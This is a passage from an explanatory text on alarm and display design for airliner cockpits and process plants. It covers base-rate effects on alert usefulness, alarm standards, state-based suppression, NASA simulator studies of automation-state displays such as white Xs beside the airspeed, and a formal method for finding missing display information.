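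Even a context-dependent alert can come too late if the problem starts at a low enough altitude. The group therefore allowed manufacturers to combine it with protection that adds thrust automatically. It also recommended that the FAA look at unstable approaches, since a crew that goes around early never reaches the low-energy condition. Crews are often reluctant to go around, and the group doubted that technology alone could change that.

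The working group delivered reports on low-speed alerting in 2011 and 2013, but as of the 2021 report, the FAA had issued no additional operational requirements in response to them.

### How rare events make most alerts needless

In some of the accidents that Sherry and Mauro analysed, the automation stopped holding the target speed. In principle, a system could alert the crew to that mode change as soon as it happened, which would be earlier than any alert on speed.

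Such modes are usually harmless. Suppose a mode becomes active 10 million times across a fleet and needs action in 100 of those cases. If every occurrence triggered an alert, 99.999 percent of the alerts would be needless.

Designers can add a *context filter*, which holds the alert back unless other conditions also suggest trouble. Suppose that the filter removes 99.9 percent of the needless alerts and keeps 95 percent of the needed ones. These are invented figures, and good ones by most standards. The filter leaves

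9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 needless alerts

and

100 × 0.95 = 95 needed alerts.

The share of alerts that call for action is

95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.94 percent,

or about one in 106. The general formula is

P(action needed | alert) = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

where

- p is the share of occurrences that need action, here 0.00001;
- h is the share of needed alerts that the filter keeps, here 0.95;
- f is the share of needless alerts that it lets through, here 0.001.

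When p is this small, the result depends almost entirely on how f compares with p. Each filter below keeps 95 of the 100 needed alerts.

| Needless alerts removed | Needless alerts left | Share of alerts that need action |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.999% | 100 | 49% |

An alert that is needless 99 percent of the time may still be tolerable if it is rare and quick to dismiss. If the mode becomes active once a flight and a pilot makes 400 flights a year, that pilot hears the filtered alert about once every two and a half years. If each alert takes five seconds to check and dismiss, crews spend about nine minutes on needless alerts for every needed one, which is a short time to spend to prevent a stall. The alert would be much harder to accept if pilots had to go around each time, because they would make about 105 needless go-arounds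 for every needed one.

The number of different alerts matters too. If a cockpit had 200 alerts as good as this one, each for a mode that becomes active once a flight, the designer of any single alert could show that it hardly ever sounds. But the pilot would still hear an alert about every five flights, and almost all of them would be needless.

The filter also removes five of the 100 needed alerts. Without it, the alert sounds in all 100 cases, but pilots who hear it on every flight will soon stop paying attention to it. If they responded to 10 percent of unfiltered alerts and 80 percent of filtered ones, they would catch 10 of the 100 cases without the filter and 76 with it. That advantage shrinks if pilots come to rely on the alert and check the mode less often themselves, because then nobody catches the five cases whose alerts were removed.

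### What an alarm interrupts

Nine minutes is a small loss only if every five seconds of a pilot's attention matters equally. Losing five seconds matters very little in cruise but can matter a lot during a landing. The researcher David Woods made a related argument about alarms in general, drawing on field studies of how people manage faults in work such as flying, anaesthesia and process control. In these settings the process keeps running while people deal with a problem, so they have to keep it stable and find out what is wrong at the same time, often under time pressure.

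Because an alarm draws the operator from one task to another, Woods treats alarms as a way of directing attention. On this view, a designer has to consider what the alarm will interrupt as well as whether the condition it signals is present. A correct alarm can do harm if it pulls the operator away from something more urgent, much as the speedbrake messages occupied the crew of Turkish Airlines 1951.

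The operator also has to decide whether to switch tasks. A plain buzzer doesn't help with this, because the operator has to stop and look to find out whether the interruption was worthwhile. A signal that indicates roughly what the problem is and how urgent it is lets the operator decide before stopping. In an experiment by Ho and colleagues, people performed an air traffic control task better when they automatically received information about the task waiting for them. The information was visual, so they still had to look away briefly to read it. A sound or vibration might avoid that.

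Timing can also help, because operators are easier to interrupt between tasks. If a descent is due in ten minutes and the active mode will not start it, the alert can wait until the pilot has finished a checklist. A low-energy alert at 300 feet has to sound immediately and will almost certainly interrupt a landing, so it must be right much more often to be worth having.

### What the standards count as an alarm

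Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, have formal guidance on which signals should be alarms. The main documents are ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), or ISA-18.2, and IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), or IEC 62682, which began as an adaptation of the ISA standard. An older guide, EEMUA 191, comes from a British-based association of equipment users. Its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

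exida's *Alarm Management*, a consultancy's explanation of the ISA and IEC standards, takes their definition phrase by phrase. An alarm is an audible or visible signal to the operator of a malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The online glossary of EEMUA also mentions malfunctions and abnormal conditions, but not a response. The difference may be smaller in the guide itself, since PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the new edition brings its terminology into line with the latest standards.

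Because of the extra phrase, a designer who wants to justify an alarm has to name the response and show that the operator has time to make it. The IEC standard shows this on a timeline with the alarm's setting, the time allowed for a response and the point where the consequence occurs. The reasoning is the same as for the airliner losing speed on approach. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal should not be an alarm, however abnormal the condition.

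Plants can still report such conditions less intrusively. EEMUA uses the term *alert* for a signal about changes that may need assessment or action "when time allows". Its guide also distinguishes events and prompts from alarms.

Neither definition deals well with normal behaviour that needs action. The examples below are invented.

| Situation | EEMUA's glossary | ISA and IEC |
|---|---|---|
| A pump stops on schedule | Not an alarm | Not an alarm |
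| A spare pump fails, and its repair can wait a week | Alarm | Not an alarm |
| The only cooling pump fails | Alarm | Alarm |
| A controller holds a tank at its usual level, but the next batch needs the tank empty in ten minutes | Not an alarm | Not an alarm |

In the last case, the operator has to act within minutes, although nothing has malfunctioned or deviated from its set value. A designer could argue that the mismatch between the tank and the schedule is an abnormal condition and so fits the definition, but the alarm system would need the schedule to detect it. Requiring every alarm to need a response removes alarms that nobody has to act on, but does little to add the missing ones.

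### Alarms that depend on the state of the plant

Many plants set their alarms for steady running. According to *The Alarm System from the Operator's Perspective* (1999), such systems work quite well in normal operation, but even a minor disturbance sets off more alarms than anyone can manage. Its author thought operators had almost no influence on the original design. A Brazilian crew had a similar problem during instrument tests.

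A *state-based alarm* has different settings for different states. For example, a pump's low-flow alarm is useful only when the pump should be running. But a rule that suppresses the alarm whenever the pump has stopped will also suppress it when the pump stops by itself and the operator needs to know.

Suppose operators deliberately stop a pump 999 times for every time it stops by itself. A rule that suppresses the alarm whenever the pump is stopped removes the 999 needless alarms, but also the one that was needed. A better rule suppresses the alarm only after someone has commanded the pump to stop, which keeps the needed alarm. This rule still fails if an operator stops the wrong pump, because the system has no information about which pump the operator meant to stop.

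Suppression is most dangerous when the fault that causes the problem also switches off the alarm. Suppose a low-energy alert is switched off close to the ground and gets its height reading from the same altimeter as the autothrottle. A false reading like the one on Turkish Airlines 1951 would then both cut the thrust and silence the alert. The filter in the earlier example suppressed 5 percent of needed alerts on average, but it would suppress all of them for this kind of fault. Designers can guard against this by using separate sensors for the alert and the autothrottle or by checking the height against other data.

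It also matters whether the operator can still find a suppressed alarm. *Principles for alarm systems design* uses *alarm filtering* for the strictest form of suppression, in which the operator cannot access the signal anywhere in the system. The IEC standard covers displays that list the alarms suppressed by design, and *shelving*, in which an operator temporarily puts an alarm aside, with a review of alarms at shift changes. It also has plants monitor for unauthorised suppression. These measures help operators who suspect that something is missing, but others are unlikely to open the list.

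### Graded alerts

Designers can make a doubtful alert less intrusive instead of suppressing it. Airliners already grade alerts by urgency, as warnings, cautions and advisories. Designers can also grade them by probability. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed this in 1988 as a *likelihood alarm display*, in which the signal indicates how likely the event is.

Grading can make some of the alerts in the earlier example worth an interruption. The filter left 95 needed alerts and 10,000 needless ones. Suppose a stricter test, which also requires the speed to be falling quickly, picks out 80 of the needed alerts and 100 of the needless ones. The system plays a sound for these 180 alerts, 44 percent of which are needed. It shows only a small light for the other 9,915, of which 0.15 percent are needed.

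The pilot now has a good reason to respond to the sound immediately. But 15 needed alerts appear only as a light, and pilots will probably overlook some of them because the light is almost always needless. The light can still help a pilot who is already wondering about the speed. It can also change to a sound if the condition gets worse, as long as the pilot still has enough time to act.

### Notifications that operators set themselves

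All of these methods require a designer to predict the context. Guerlain and Bullemer proposed letting the operator supply it. *Method and apparatus for user-initiated alarms in process control system* (Guerlain, 2002), a patent assigned to the control systems company Honeywell, describes how this would work in a process plant.

The patent notes that operators often need to know when a reading reaches some value well inside its alarm limits, because that is when they have to take the next step. Some left chart recorder doors open to remind themselves to watch the recorders. In extreme cases, operators got round security controls and changed the preset alarm limits to use the alarm as a reminder, like the operators who moved an alarm setting while filling a tank. Guerlain considers this dangerous because the operator may forget to restore the limit or to tell the next shift, and the plant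 then has no warning of an unsafe condition.

In the patented system, operators add their own notifications without changing the preset limits. They choose a reading, a value and a comparison, such as "equal to" or "more than". They can also compare two readings, request a notification when a pump changes state, or combine conditions, such as a tank being half full and its contents having reached 90 °C. To screen out brief fluctuations, they can require a condition to last for several minutes. They also choose whether the system responds with a message, a sound or a graph. Each notification can have an expiry time, and the next shift can read the list to see what the previous shift was waiting for.

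These notifications largely avoid the base-rate problem. An operator who asks to know when a tank is half full usually plans to do something at that point, so most notifications come when the operator needs to act. They can also mark moments when everything is normal, which fall outside the standards' definitions of an alarm. The patent describes the system in detail but reports no trial of whether it helps operators intervene sooner or miss less.

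The method would have to be much faster in a cockpit. In the patent's example, the system checks a reading every 1 to 60 minutes, but Asiana 214 became dangerously slow in less than half a minute. The method could suit slower tasks, such as a descent. A pilot could ask for a message if the aircraft was still at 35,000 feet two miles past the planned descent point. The message would come whether the cause was the controller, the wrong mode or a mistyped altitude.

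A notification can only help if operators think to set it. They can set one for a moment they expect but might forget, such as a tank filling up. The Asiana pilots thought the autothrottle was controlling their speed, so they had no reason to set a notification for when it stopped.

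## Cockpit displays that show what the automation is controlling

The Asiana pilots could have worked out from the Boeing 777's mode annunciator that nothing was controlling their speed, but only by combining separate labels. Researchers have since designed several displays that show this more directly.

### Reading the labels

The annunciator has three columns: one for the autothrottle, one for turning, and one for pitch, which is how far the nose points up or down. A separate status field shows whether the autopilot is on. To find out whether anything automatic is controlling the airspeed, a pilot has to:

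1. Read the autothrottle label.
2. Recall what it means. With SPD, the autothrottle is controlling the speed. With THR or HOLD, it is engaged but is not controlling the speed.
3. If the label is not SPD, read the pitch label, because the autopilot may be controlling the speed by raising and lowering the nose.
4. Recall whether that pitch mode controls speed. FLCH SPD, the label for flight level change, and VNAV SPD both do.
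5. Check the status field. If only the flight director is on, the pilot has to do the flying.

| Autothrottle label | Pitch label | Status | What is controlling the airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | G/S (following the glideslope) | Autopilot on | The autothrottle |
| THR | FLCH SPD | Autopilot on | The autopilot |
| HOLD | FLCH SPD | Autopilot on | The autopilot |
| HOLD | FLCH SPD | Flight director only | Nothing automatic |

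The last row shows the combination displayed on Asiana 214. It differs from the row above only in the status field, and its pitch label still ends in "SPD". A pilot who read only that label could easily conclude that the automation was controlling the speed.

Pilots also need a lot of knowledge to interpret the labels. Boeing researchers quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation wrote in 2004 that a typical airliner may have about 25 modes for thrust, turning and vertical flight. Some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the stored flight plan. A pilot who assumes this can read the label correctly and still expect the aircraft to level off at the wrong altitude. Pilots' glances at the annunciator average less than half a second, which leaves little time for a five-step inference.

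### What the interface should convey

Mumaw lists seven things a cockpit interface should show the crew about the automation. Each appears below with a question it answers and an example from earlier cases.

| What to convey | The pilot's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | What is it doing? | The autothrottle is in hold mode. |
| Targets | What is it trying to reach? | The target altitude is 3,000 feet, so flight level change will start a climb. |
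| Limits in reaching the targets | Can it get there? | The aircraft is too fast to turn onto the localizer in time. |
| Approach to a boundary | How close is it to trouble? | A turn has raised the stalling speed and reduced the margin above it. |
| Data validity | Is it using correct information? | A radio altimeter is giving a false height. |
| Reasonableness | Does this make sense for the flight? | The autothrottle is cutting thrust for a landing while the aircraft is still high. |
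| How to intervene | What will change it? | The autopilot will not turn the aircraft yet, so the pilot has to turn it by hand. |

The 777's labels mainly show state, and pilots have to work out much of the rest. Some items on the list are also much harder to display than others.

NASA researchers designed a diagram that shows how flight data reach the instruments and the automation, and whether the data are valid. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues explain in *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents* that green marks valid data, white marks usable data of lower quality and amber marks invalid data. A pilot can see which systems depend on a bad source.

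But the diagram can only mark data as invalid if something has detected the fault. Aircraft often compare several sensors and reject the one that disagrees, which fails if most of them are wrong in the same way. On an XL Airways Germany flight in 2008, two sensors froze and agreed with each other, so the system rejected the one that worked, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. A diagram based on that comparison would have shown the false data in green. Etherington and colleagues note that skilled pilots can sometimes catch such errors by checking whether an airspeed makes sense given the aircraft's attitude and power. This check is close to what Mumaw means by reasonableness, and it requires information from outside the faulty system.

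Showing pilots the aircraft's limits can change how they fly, though not always for the better. In one simulator experiment, sixteen pilots used a display that showed how these limits shifted as the aircraft's configuration changed. They kept larger speed margins and spent less time below the advised minimum on final approach, but they also strayed further from their target speed. In another, sixteen Airbus pilots preferred a new display of the limits, but their flying did not clearly improve, so pilots' approval of a display is weak evidence that it helps them intervene.

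### Four designs applied to earlier cases

Four designs each show part of what Mumaw asks for. One puts a green border around every value the automation is controlling. NASA's *enhanced airspeed control indicator* puts white Xs beside the airspeed when the automation is not controlling it. A configuration display by Sherry and Donnelly appears when a main automatic function switches on or off. *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) calls the fourth design an "interpreter" display. It shows what the automation is doing and what it will do next.

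The four designs would respond differently to the cases below. The responses described are inferences from how each design works, because nobody has tested all four on the same events.

| Design | Asiana 214: autothrottle in hold, autopilot off | American 903: autothrottle disengages in a turn | VNAV ALT: aircraft will not start its descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green borders | Airspeed has no border | Border around the airspeed disappears | Border around the altitude stays |
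| White Xs | Xs appear | Xs appear | No Xs, because the speed is under control |
| Configuration display | Appears briefly when the pilot switches off the autopilot, with the autothrottle shown as engaged | Appears and flashes | Does not appear |
| Interpreter display | Should show that nothing is holding the speed | Should show the same | Should show the aircraft staying at its cruising altitude |

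The configuration display does badly on Asiana 214 because the autothrottle stays engaged in hold mode. Sherry and Donnelly designed the display for functions that disengage, and they treat dormant modes as a separate problem that needs a different display. Three of the four designs fail in the VNAV ALT case because the automation is controlling both speed and altitude well, but the pilot needs to know what will happen at the planned descent point.

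### Green borders

The green borders are meant to show what the automation controls, while the usual labels at the top of the display still show how. If the labels read SPD, LOC and G/S, green borders surround the airspeed, the localizer scale and the glideslope scale. A border appears when the automation takes control of a value and disappears when it gives up control.

Pilots look at the airspeed far more often than at the mode annunciator, so this design mainly helps those who would otherwise not check the annunciator. Pilots also have to infer somewhat less, because the border means the same thing whether the autothrottle or the autopilot is holding the speed.

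Its designers tested it with 20 people, 12 of them qualified pilots and the other 8 mainly aerospace engineers. Their flying experience ranged from none to 11,000 hours and averaged 946. Each person monitored five simulated situations on a virtual 777 instrument panel, with both the standard display and the new one, in random order. They had to call out every 10-knot change in speed, every 100-foot change in altitude and every change of mode.

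With the green borders, *fixations*, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, were significantly shorter, and participants rated their workload as significantly lower. Pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, did not differ significantly.

The shorter fixations could plausibly mean that people understood the display faster, as the designers believed, but they could also mean that people took in less. In the small study by Diez and colleagues, pilots looked longer at the readings they later remembered.

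The experiment cannot settle this because participants did not have to understand the modes. Some did not know the 777, so the instructions emphasised noticing that a label had changed, whatever it meant. Nobody had to intervene, so the results do not show whether green borders would lead a pilot to add thrust sooner. The autopilot was also on throughout, so the experiment did not test the combination that the Asiana crew faced.

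Another weakness is that, to detect trouble, a pilot would have to notice that the airspeed no longer had a border. People generally find it harder to spot that something has disappeared than that something has been added.

### White Xs beside the airspeed

NASA's indicator, which builds on a 2014 proposal by Sherry and Mauro, instead adds marks when the automation is not actively controlling to a target airspeed. Pairs of white Xs appear in three places on the airspeed scale: beside the selected speed at the top, beside the current speed in the middle, and beside the target marker.

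The Xs depend on the automation's state, so they can appear before the aircraft has lost any speed. Like the green borders, they are where pilots already look.

Sherry, Mauro and Trippe (2019) tested a modified airspeed scale of this kind in *Design of a Primary Flight Display to Avoid Decelerating Below the Minimum*. Pilots responded faster with it but were not correct more often. Faster responses can still be valuable when a few seconds determine whether the pilots recover or crash.

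NASA then tried the indicator with airline crews in a full-motion simulator whose displays resembled those of a Boeing 787. *Usability Evaluation of Indicators of Energy-Related Problems in Commercial Airline Flight Decks* (Evans, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the standard display and two alternatives. One added symbols showing where the aircraft was heading, how far its speed was from the target and whether it was speeding up or slowing down. The other had the same symbols plus a spoken alert.

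The researchers made the autothrottle fail silently, either in cruise or as the aircraft descended into a holding pattern, much as on American 903. At the same moment, a message about other traffic or a change of runway distracted the crew. They measured how much speed the aircraft lost before a pilot recognised the problem.

| Display | Approximate number of flights | Median speed lost |
|---|---|---|
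| Standard | 9 | 25 knots |
| White Xs | 17 | 16 knots |
| Flight path and speed symbols | 5 | 13 knots |
| The same symbols with a spoken alert | 14 | 13 knots |

The numbers of flights are small and uneven, and are estimates based on the questionnaires, which both pilots filled in after each flight. The last two displays come from a later experiment. Evans and colleagues also call the speed figures medians in one place and means in another.

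The median loss was 9 knots smaller with the Xs. Eye-tracking data from the same series allow a rough conversion to seconds. In *Regarding Pilot Usage of Display Technologies for Improving Awareness of Aircraft System States*, Daniels, Ferguson and colleagues describe one flight that lost 25 knots in 49 seconds and another that lost about 84 knots in 102 seconds. At those rates, losing 9 knots takes between 11 and 18 seconds. The crew of Asiana 214 took about that long to act after becoming aware of the problem.

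The pilots' results varied widely around the median, however. Some noticed the Xs immediately and corrected the problem before the aircraft began to slow. In two cases, about one flight in eight, the pilots recognised the loss of speed only when the stick shaker went off.

The display showed the Xs in both the 49-second and the 102-second flights. In the 49-second flight, the pilot flying spent 23 seconds looking out of the window, 16 at other displays and 10 at the main flight display. The eye tracker showed that the pilot looked at the Xs, but the pilot did not acknowledge the falling speed until the end of the 49 seconds. In the 102-second flight, the pilot recognised the problem when the stick shaker activated. Daniels and colleagues suggest that the pilot in the 49-second flight either had too little training with the Xs or saw them without taking them in.

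The pilots' comments also suggest this. They rated the indicator highly, but one called it "not extremely noticeable", and others wanted the Xs to be red or amber, to flash or to come with a tone. The Xs are white, like the numbers on the scale, so they can blend in.

The autothrottle had failed in every flight in the comparison, so someone always had to act, as in older studies of monitoring. The results therefore cannot show whether pilots can tell when the Xs matter.

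### Sounds and signals at the edge of vision

The spoken alert in the NASA experiment called out "airspeed" when the speed was 10 knots from the selected value, and "airspeed, airspeed" when it was more than 20 knots away. It repeated as the difference grew. The pilots' responses varied least with this alert, and none of them triggered the stick shaker.

Pilots can hear a voice alert wherever they are looking. But this alert cannot sound until the aircraft is 10 knots off its intended speed, while the Xs can appear before the aircraft slows at all. Evans and colleagues chose 10 knots to avoid needless alerts in turbulence.

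Pilots with the spoken alert corrected the speed quickly but sometimes reported a poorer grasp of the situation. In the holding pattern, they rated their awareness at 9.4 on average, compared with 59.0 for pilots with the standard display. Evans and colleagues suggest that pilots with the alert may have acted before finding out why the speed was falling. But the comparison is unfair because the flights with the spoken alert also included blocked speed sensors later. In cruise, where both groups faced the same problem, pilots with the spoken alert rated their awareness higher (110.7 versus 74.3).

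Acting first may be right anyway, because an aircraft that is running out of speed needs thrust whatever the reason. But if the airspeed reading is wrong, adding thrust could make the aircraft fly too fast.

Professional pilots in the green-border study strongly opposed having a voice announce every mode change. A flight can have about 35 mode changes, most of which need no response. A voice that speaks only when the speed is well off target interrupts much less often.

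A less obtrusive option is a display designed for peripheral vision. In a simulator study, Nikolic and Sarter (2001) compared standard mode labels with two such displays, which marked changes in the automation that the pilots had not commanded. With either display, pilots detected more of these changes and responded faster than with the standard labels, and their performance on other visual tasks suffered no more.

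This helps with changes that nobody expects, but the pilot still has to read the label and know what it means.

### A display that appears when the configuration changes

Sherry and Donnelly's display addresses silent disengagements with a diagram of how commands flow through the automation to the engines and control surfaces. Switches in the diagram show which functions are connected. Targets from the flight computer are magenta, targets the pilots have set on the control panel are green, and the pilots' own movements of the stick and throttle levers are white. A disconnected source is grey.

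The diagram stays hidden until the configuration changes. If a pilot made the change, the diagram appears for 5 seconds without flashing. If the automation made the change, the affected parts flash for 3 seconds, and the diagram stays until a pilot touches the screen. On American 903, the autothrottle parts would have flashed and turned grey, and the throttle levers would have appeared in white as the source of thrust commands.

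If a pilot switches off the wrong function, the diagram appears without flashing, just as it would for a deliberate choice, and the crew has 5 seconds to notice the mistake.

A change that should have happened but did not is an even bigger problem for the diagram. In one of Sherry and Donnelly's planned test scenarios, a controller asks for a temporary change of course, and the monitoring pilot then forgets to reconnect the automatic navigation that follows the planned route. The aircraft flies straight past a turn. The diagram would have appeared when the pilot disconnected the navigation, but nothing would trigger it later, when the pilot failed to reconnect the navigation.

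The planned experiment has a better design than most. Each pilot would see 16 situations, half normal and half with a problem. Half the pilots would use a traditional 777 cockpit and half a cockpit with the new display. The researchers would time how long each pilot took to say that the configuration had changed. But a pilot could name every change quickly without knowing which ones required action.

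Sherry and Donnelly report that preliminary results show the display draws pilots' attention to changes and does not interfere with their other work, but they give no figures. In *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020) later compared the display with a 787-style cockpit in NASA's simulator. They evaluated it through guided discussion and pilots' comments, and also collected eye-tracking and flight data. Discussion and comments are better at revealing whether pilots find a display clear than whether they intervene sooner.

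Pilots who tried the display suggested adding the probability of the latest change, based on past flights. Sherry and Donnelly's mock-up shows a probability of 8 percent. A rare change deserves a second look, but the probability is a poor guide to whether the aircraft needs help, because the crew may have wanted a rare change and even a common one can be dangerous near the ground.

### A display of what happens next

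Mumaw's interpreter display is the only one of the four designs aimed mainly at pilots who have read the mode but do not know what it implies. Mumaw sums up its content in two questions: "What's it doing now? What will it do next?" The display shows the answers as simple graphics on an extra screen that airlines could add to existing aircraft. It needs no trigger, because the automation is always doing something that the display can show.

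Showing what the automation will do next matters most for problems that have not started yet. Suppose an aircraft is cruising at 35,000 feet in VNAV ALT, with its planned descent point 20 miles ahead. If the display showed only the present, the pilot would see level flight at the right altitude and have no cause for concern. With the predicted path also displayed, the pilot could see that the aircraft will stay level past the descent point. At 8 miles a minute, that would leave more than two minutes to select another mode.

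The prediction has to come from the rules that the automation follows. A display that only extended the aircraft's current path would miss the automatic switch to altitude capture, for example. The display also has to show when the prediction depends on something the crew has yet to do. Even a perfect prediction shows only what the automation will do. To judge whether that is right, the pilot still has to know that the air traffic controller has shortened the route or that there is a hill ahead.

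Mumaw did some initial evaluation of the design with support from the University of Iowa and NASA's Langley Research Center. The 2020 NASA simulator study, in which Mumaw also took part, looked at a similar idea called "Automation Does What?", a display meant to make crews more aware of the aircraft's path. The basic idea and pilots' reactions to it cannot establish how many wrong modes a crew would catch. Measuring that would require flights in which some predicted paths fit the plan and others do not.

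### When a correct indication needs no action

A display can accurately show what the automation is doing and still leave the pilot unsure what to do. The recorded times from Asiana Flight 214 can be used to estimate when different signals would have come.

| Signal | Time | Airspeed | Seconds before the pilot pushed the levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Xs for lack of speed control | 11:26:38 | 165 knots | 65 |
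| A signal that the speed has reached its target and nothing is holding it | 11:27:15 | 137 knots | 28 |
| A spoken alert 10 knots below the target | About 11:27:27 | 127 knots | 16 |
| The caution alert that actually sounded | 11:27:39 | 114 knots | 4 |

The Xs would have appeared earliest by far, but idle thrust was still right for the first 37 seconds, and the crew could have used that time to plan. A pilot who understood the Xs at 165 knots would have known to add thrust by hand at 137 knots. A pilot who thought the Xs required immediate action would have made the approach worse, and one who saw that all was going well despite them might have stopped thinking about them.

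Pilots would also see the Xs on many flights where nothing was wrong. When a pilot flies and sets the thrust by hand, no automation is controlling the speed, so the Xs correctly stay on. Daniels and colleagues say that the indicator also covers modes that control speed only indirectly. The more often pilots see the Xs when nothing is wrong, the less likely they are to react when the Xs are unexpected.

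The spoken alert is closer to a call for action, but it also needs context. If it counts speeds above the target as well as below, it would have sounded as soon as the Asiana crew set a target of 137 knots, when the aircraft was flying at 165 and slowing as they intended. Designers could silence the alert while the speed is moving towards a new target, but they would have to make sure it comes back on when the speed passes the target.

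The signal at 11:27:15 combines the automation's state with the aircraft's movement. It would have left the crew 28 seconds, at a height of 500 feet, and would have stayed silent while idle thrust was still useful. No one has tested this exact signal. It would probably sound needlessly when a pilot controlling the thrust by hand let the speed dip briefly, so it might need a margin of a few knots. At the rate Asiana 214 was slowing, each knot of margin would delay the signal by about a second.

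A display can also use both kinds of signal. White Xs could show that nothing is controlling the speed, then turn amber and trigger a voice alert when the speed drops below the target. Several pilots in the NASA experiment asked for something like this.

### Why cockpits have changed so little

Human factors researchers have described the faults of these interfaces for more than thirty years, and Mumaw reports that a few redesigns reduced pilots' confusion and errors. The interfaces of the newest airliners have still changed little, which Mumaw attributes to economics.

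One obstacle is the *type rating*, the qualification a pilot needs to fly a particular type of airliner. If a new version of an aircraft is similar enough to the old one, pilots can fly both on the same rating, and the airline can move them between the two. A redesigned cockpit could make the versions too different to share a rating. Airlines would then have to pay for extra training, and manufacturers would have less reason to offer the redesign.

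Retraining pilots also takes more than explaining new symbols. In the green-border study, people without flying experience adapted to the new display much better than the qualified pilots, whose training had taught them to read the old one. An experienced crew could therefore do worse at first with a new display, even if it later helps them.

To certify a new display, a manufacturer must also show regulators that it is reliable and does not mislead the crew, which is demanding when the display interprets the automation. If white Xs fail to appear when the autothrottle goes dormant, a pilot who has learned to rely on them may be worse off than one who reads the labels.

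Mumaw proposes adding the interpreter display and leaving the certified instruments as they are. This avoids some of the cost, but it gives pilots one more thing to look at, and the confusing labels remain. The extra screen would also be away from the airspeed and altitude, so a pilot who doesn't suspect a problem might not look at it. The white Xs are in the right place but have to compete with everything else there for the pilot's attention.

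## Checking a display design for missing information

Simulator trials with airline crews are slow and expensive, but designers can find some display faults without them. If a display looks the same in two situations that need different actions, even a fully attentive pilot cannot tell from it what to do. A designer can use a computer to search for such pairs before building anything.

Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, describe a method for doing this. It deals with what information the operator gets and when, and leaves aside colours, shapes and positions on the screen. The designer needs four things:

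- A *machine model* lists the automation's internal states and the events that move it from one state to another.
- The *task requirements* sort those states into classes. The operator has to know which class the machine is in and which it is about to enter, but not the exact state within a class.
- The *displayed information* specifies which events the operator can see. Some events have their own signal, some share a signal with other events and some have none.
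- An *operator model* describes how the machine works according to the manual and training.

One example is a vehicle transmission with eight internal states. The driver uses a lever to choose a low, medium or high speed, and within each speed the transmission shifts automatically between two or three torque levels. A display that reads LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH always shows the current speed correctly. But pushing the lever up from low leads to medium if the transmission is at its first or second torque level, and to high if it is at its third. Because the display doesn't show the torque level, the driver cannot predict which speed comes next.

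An alternative display splits LOW into LOW-1, for the first two levels, and LOW-2, for the third. This works only if the label changes at the shift between the second and third levels. If every automatic upshift produced the same signal, a driver might take the first signal to mean LOW-2 when the transmission had only reached its second level.

### Running the two models together

To check a display, the designer runs the machine model and the operator model side by side:

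1. Start both models in matching states. This is the first pair.
2. List every event that can happen in that machine state.
3. Work out the pair that each event leads to. If the operator can see the event, move both models. If the event shares a signal with others, move the operator model according to the signal. If the operator cannot see the event, move only the machine model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new pair until no new ones appear.
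5. Look for mismatches in all the pairs.

The method distinguishes three kinds of mismatch. The examples are earlier cases put in these terms.

| Mismatch | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Error state* | The operator model puts the machine in the wrong class. | A pilot believes the autothrottle is controlling the speed, but it is in hold mode. |
| *Blocking state* | The machine can make a displayed change that the operator model does not include. | The annunciator changes to altitude capture, a mode the pilot has never learned about. |
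| *Augmenting state* | The operator model includes a change that the machine cannot make. | A pilot expects the autopilot to turn just after takeoff, but it will not turn until the aircraft is higher. |

The requirement that the operator can always identify the class can also be written as a formula. Let s and s′ be any two sequences of events that can happen in the machine. Π(s) is what the operator can see of the sequence s, and C(s) is the class the machine ends up in. The display has enough information only if

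Π(s) = Π(s′) implies C(s) = C(s′).

In other words, two sequences that look the same to the operator must never end in classes that the operator has to tell apart.

### Two states with one label

An invented autothrottle shows how a display can fail this check. It has three internal states:

- In *speed*, it adjusts thrust to hold the target speed. The label is SPD.
- In *guarded idle*, it keeps the engines at idle but adds thrust if the speed falls to the target. The label is IDLE.
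- In *dormant idle*, it leaves the engines at idle whatever the speed. The label is also IDLE.

Pressing a DESCEND button moves the autothrottle from speed to guarded idle. After a while, the motor that moves the throttle levers switches itself off to avoid overheating, and the autothrottle becomes dormant. Nothing in the cockpit indicates this change. Pressing a SPEED button returns the autothrottle to speed from either guarded idle or dormant.

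The manual mentions only guarded idle. A pilot who knows the manual perfectly will believe that the autothrottle will prevent a low speed whether the label is SPD or IDLE. The task requires the pilot to be able to tell whether that belief is true.

| Event | Machine state | Label | Who has to prevent a low speed | Who the pilot thinks has to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Speed | SPD | Autothrottle | Autothrottle | Match |
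| Pilot presses DESCEND | Guarded idle | IDLE | Autothrottle | Autothrottle | Match |
| Motor switches off | Dormant idle | IDLE | Pilot | Autothrottle | Error state |

Pressing SPEED leads back to the first pair, so the search ends after three pairs. One of them is an error state, so the design fails.

Rewriting the manual would not solve this, because pilots still could not tell the dormant state from guarded idle. If they learned that IDLE always means they have to add thrust themselves, they would be right in the dormant state, but guarded idle would become the error state. They would then intervene when the autothrottle was about to add thrust anyway, which is safer than not intervening when they need to.

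The designer can fix the display by changing the label to NO SPD when the motor switches off. The manual also has to explain the new label. Otherwise the design has a blocking state, because the display makes a change that the operator model does not include. With both changes, all three pairs match.

### Finding the smallest display that works

A display that showed every internal state would pass this check but would be unusable on a real aircraft. Heymann and Degani therefore also describe how to derive the smallest adequate display from the machine model and the task requirements.

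The designer compares the internal states in pairs. Two states need different labels if they belong to different classes, or if the same event would take them to states that need different labels. The designer repeats the comparison until it finds no more pairs that need different labels, then merges states that can share a label. Events that never change the label can stay hidden.

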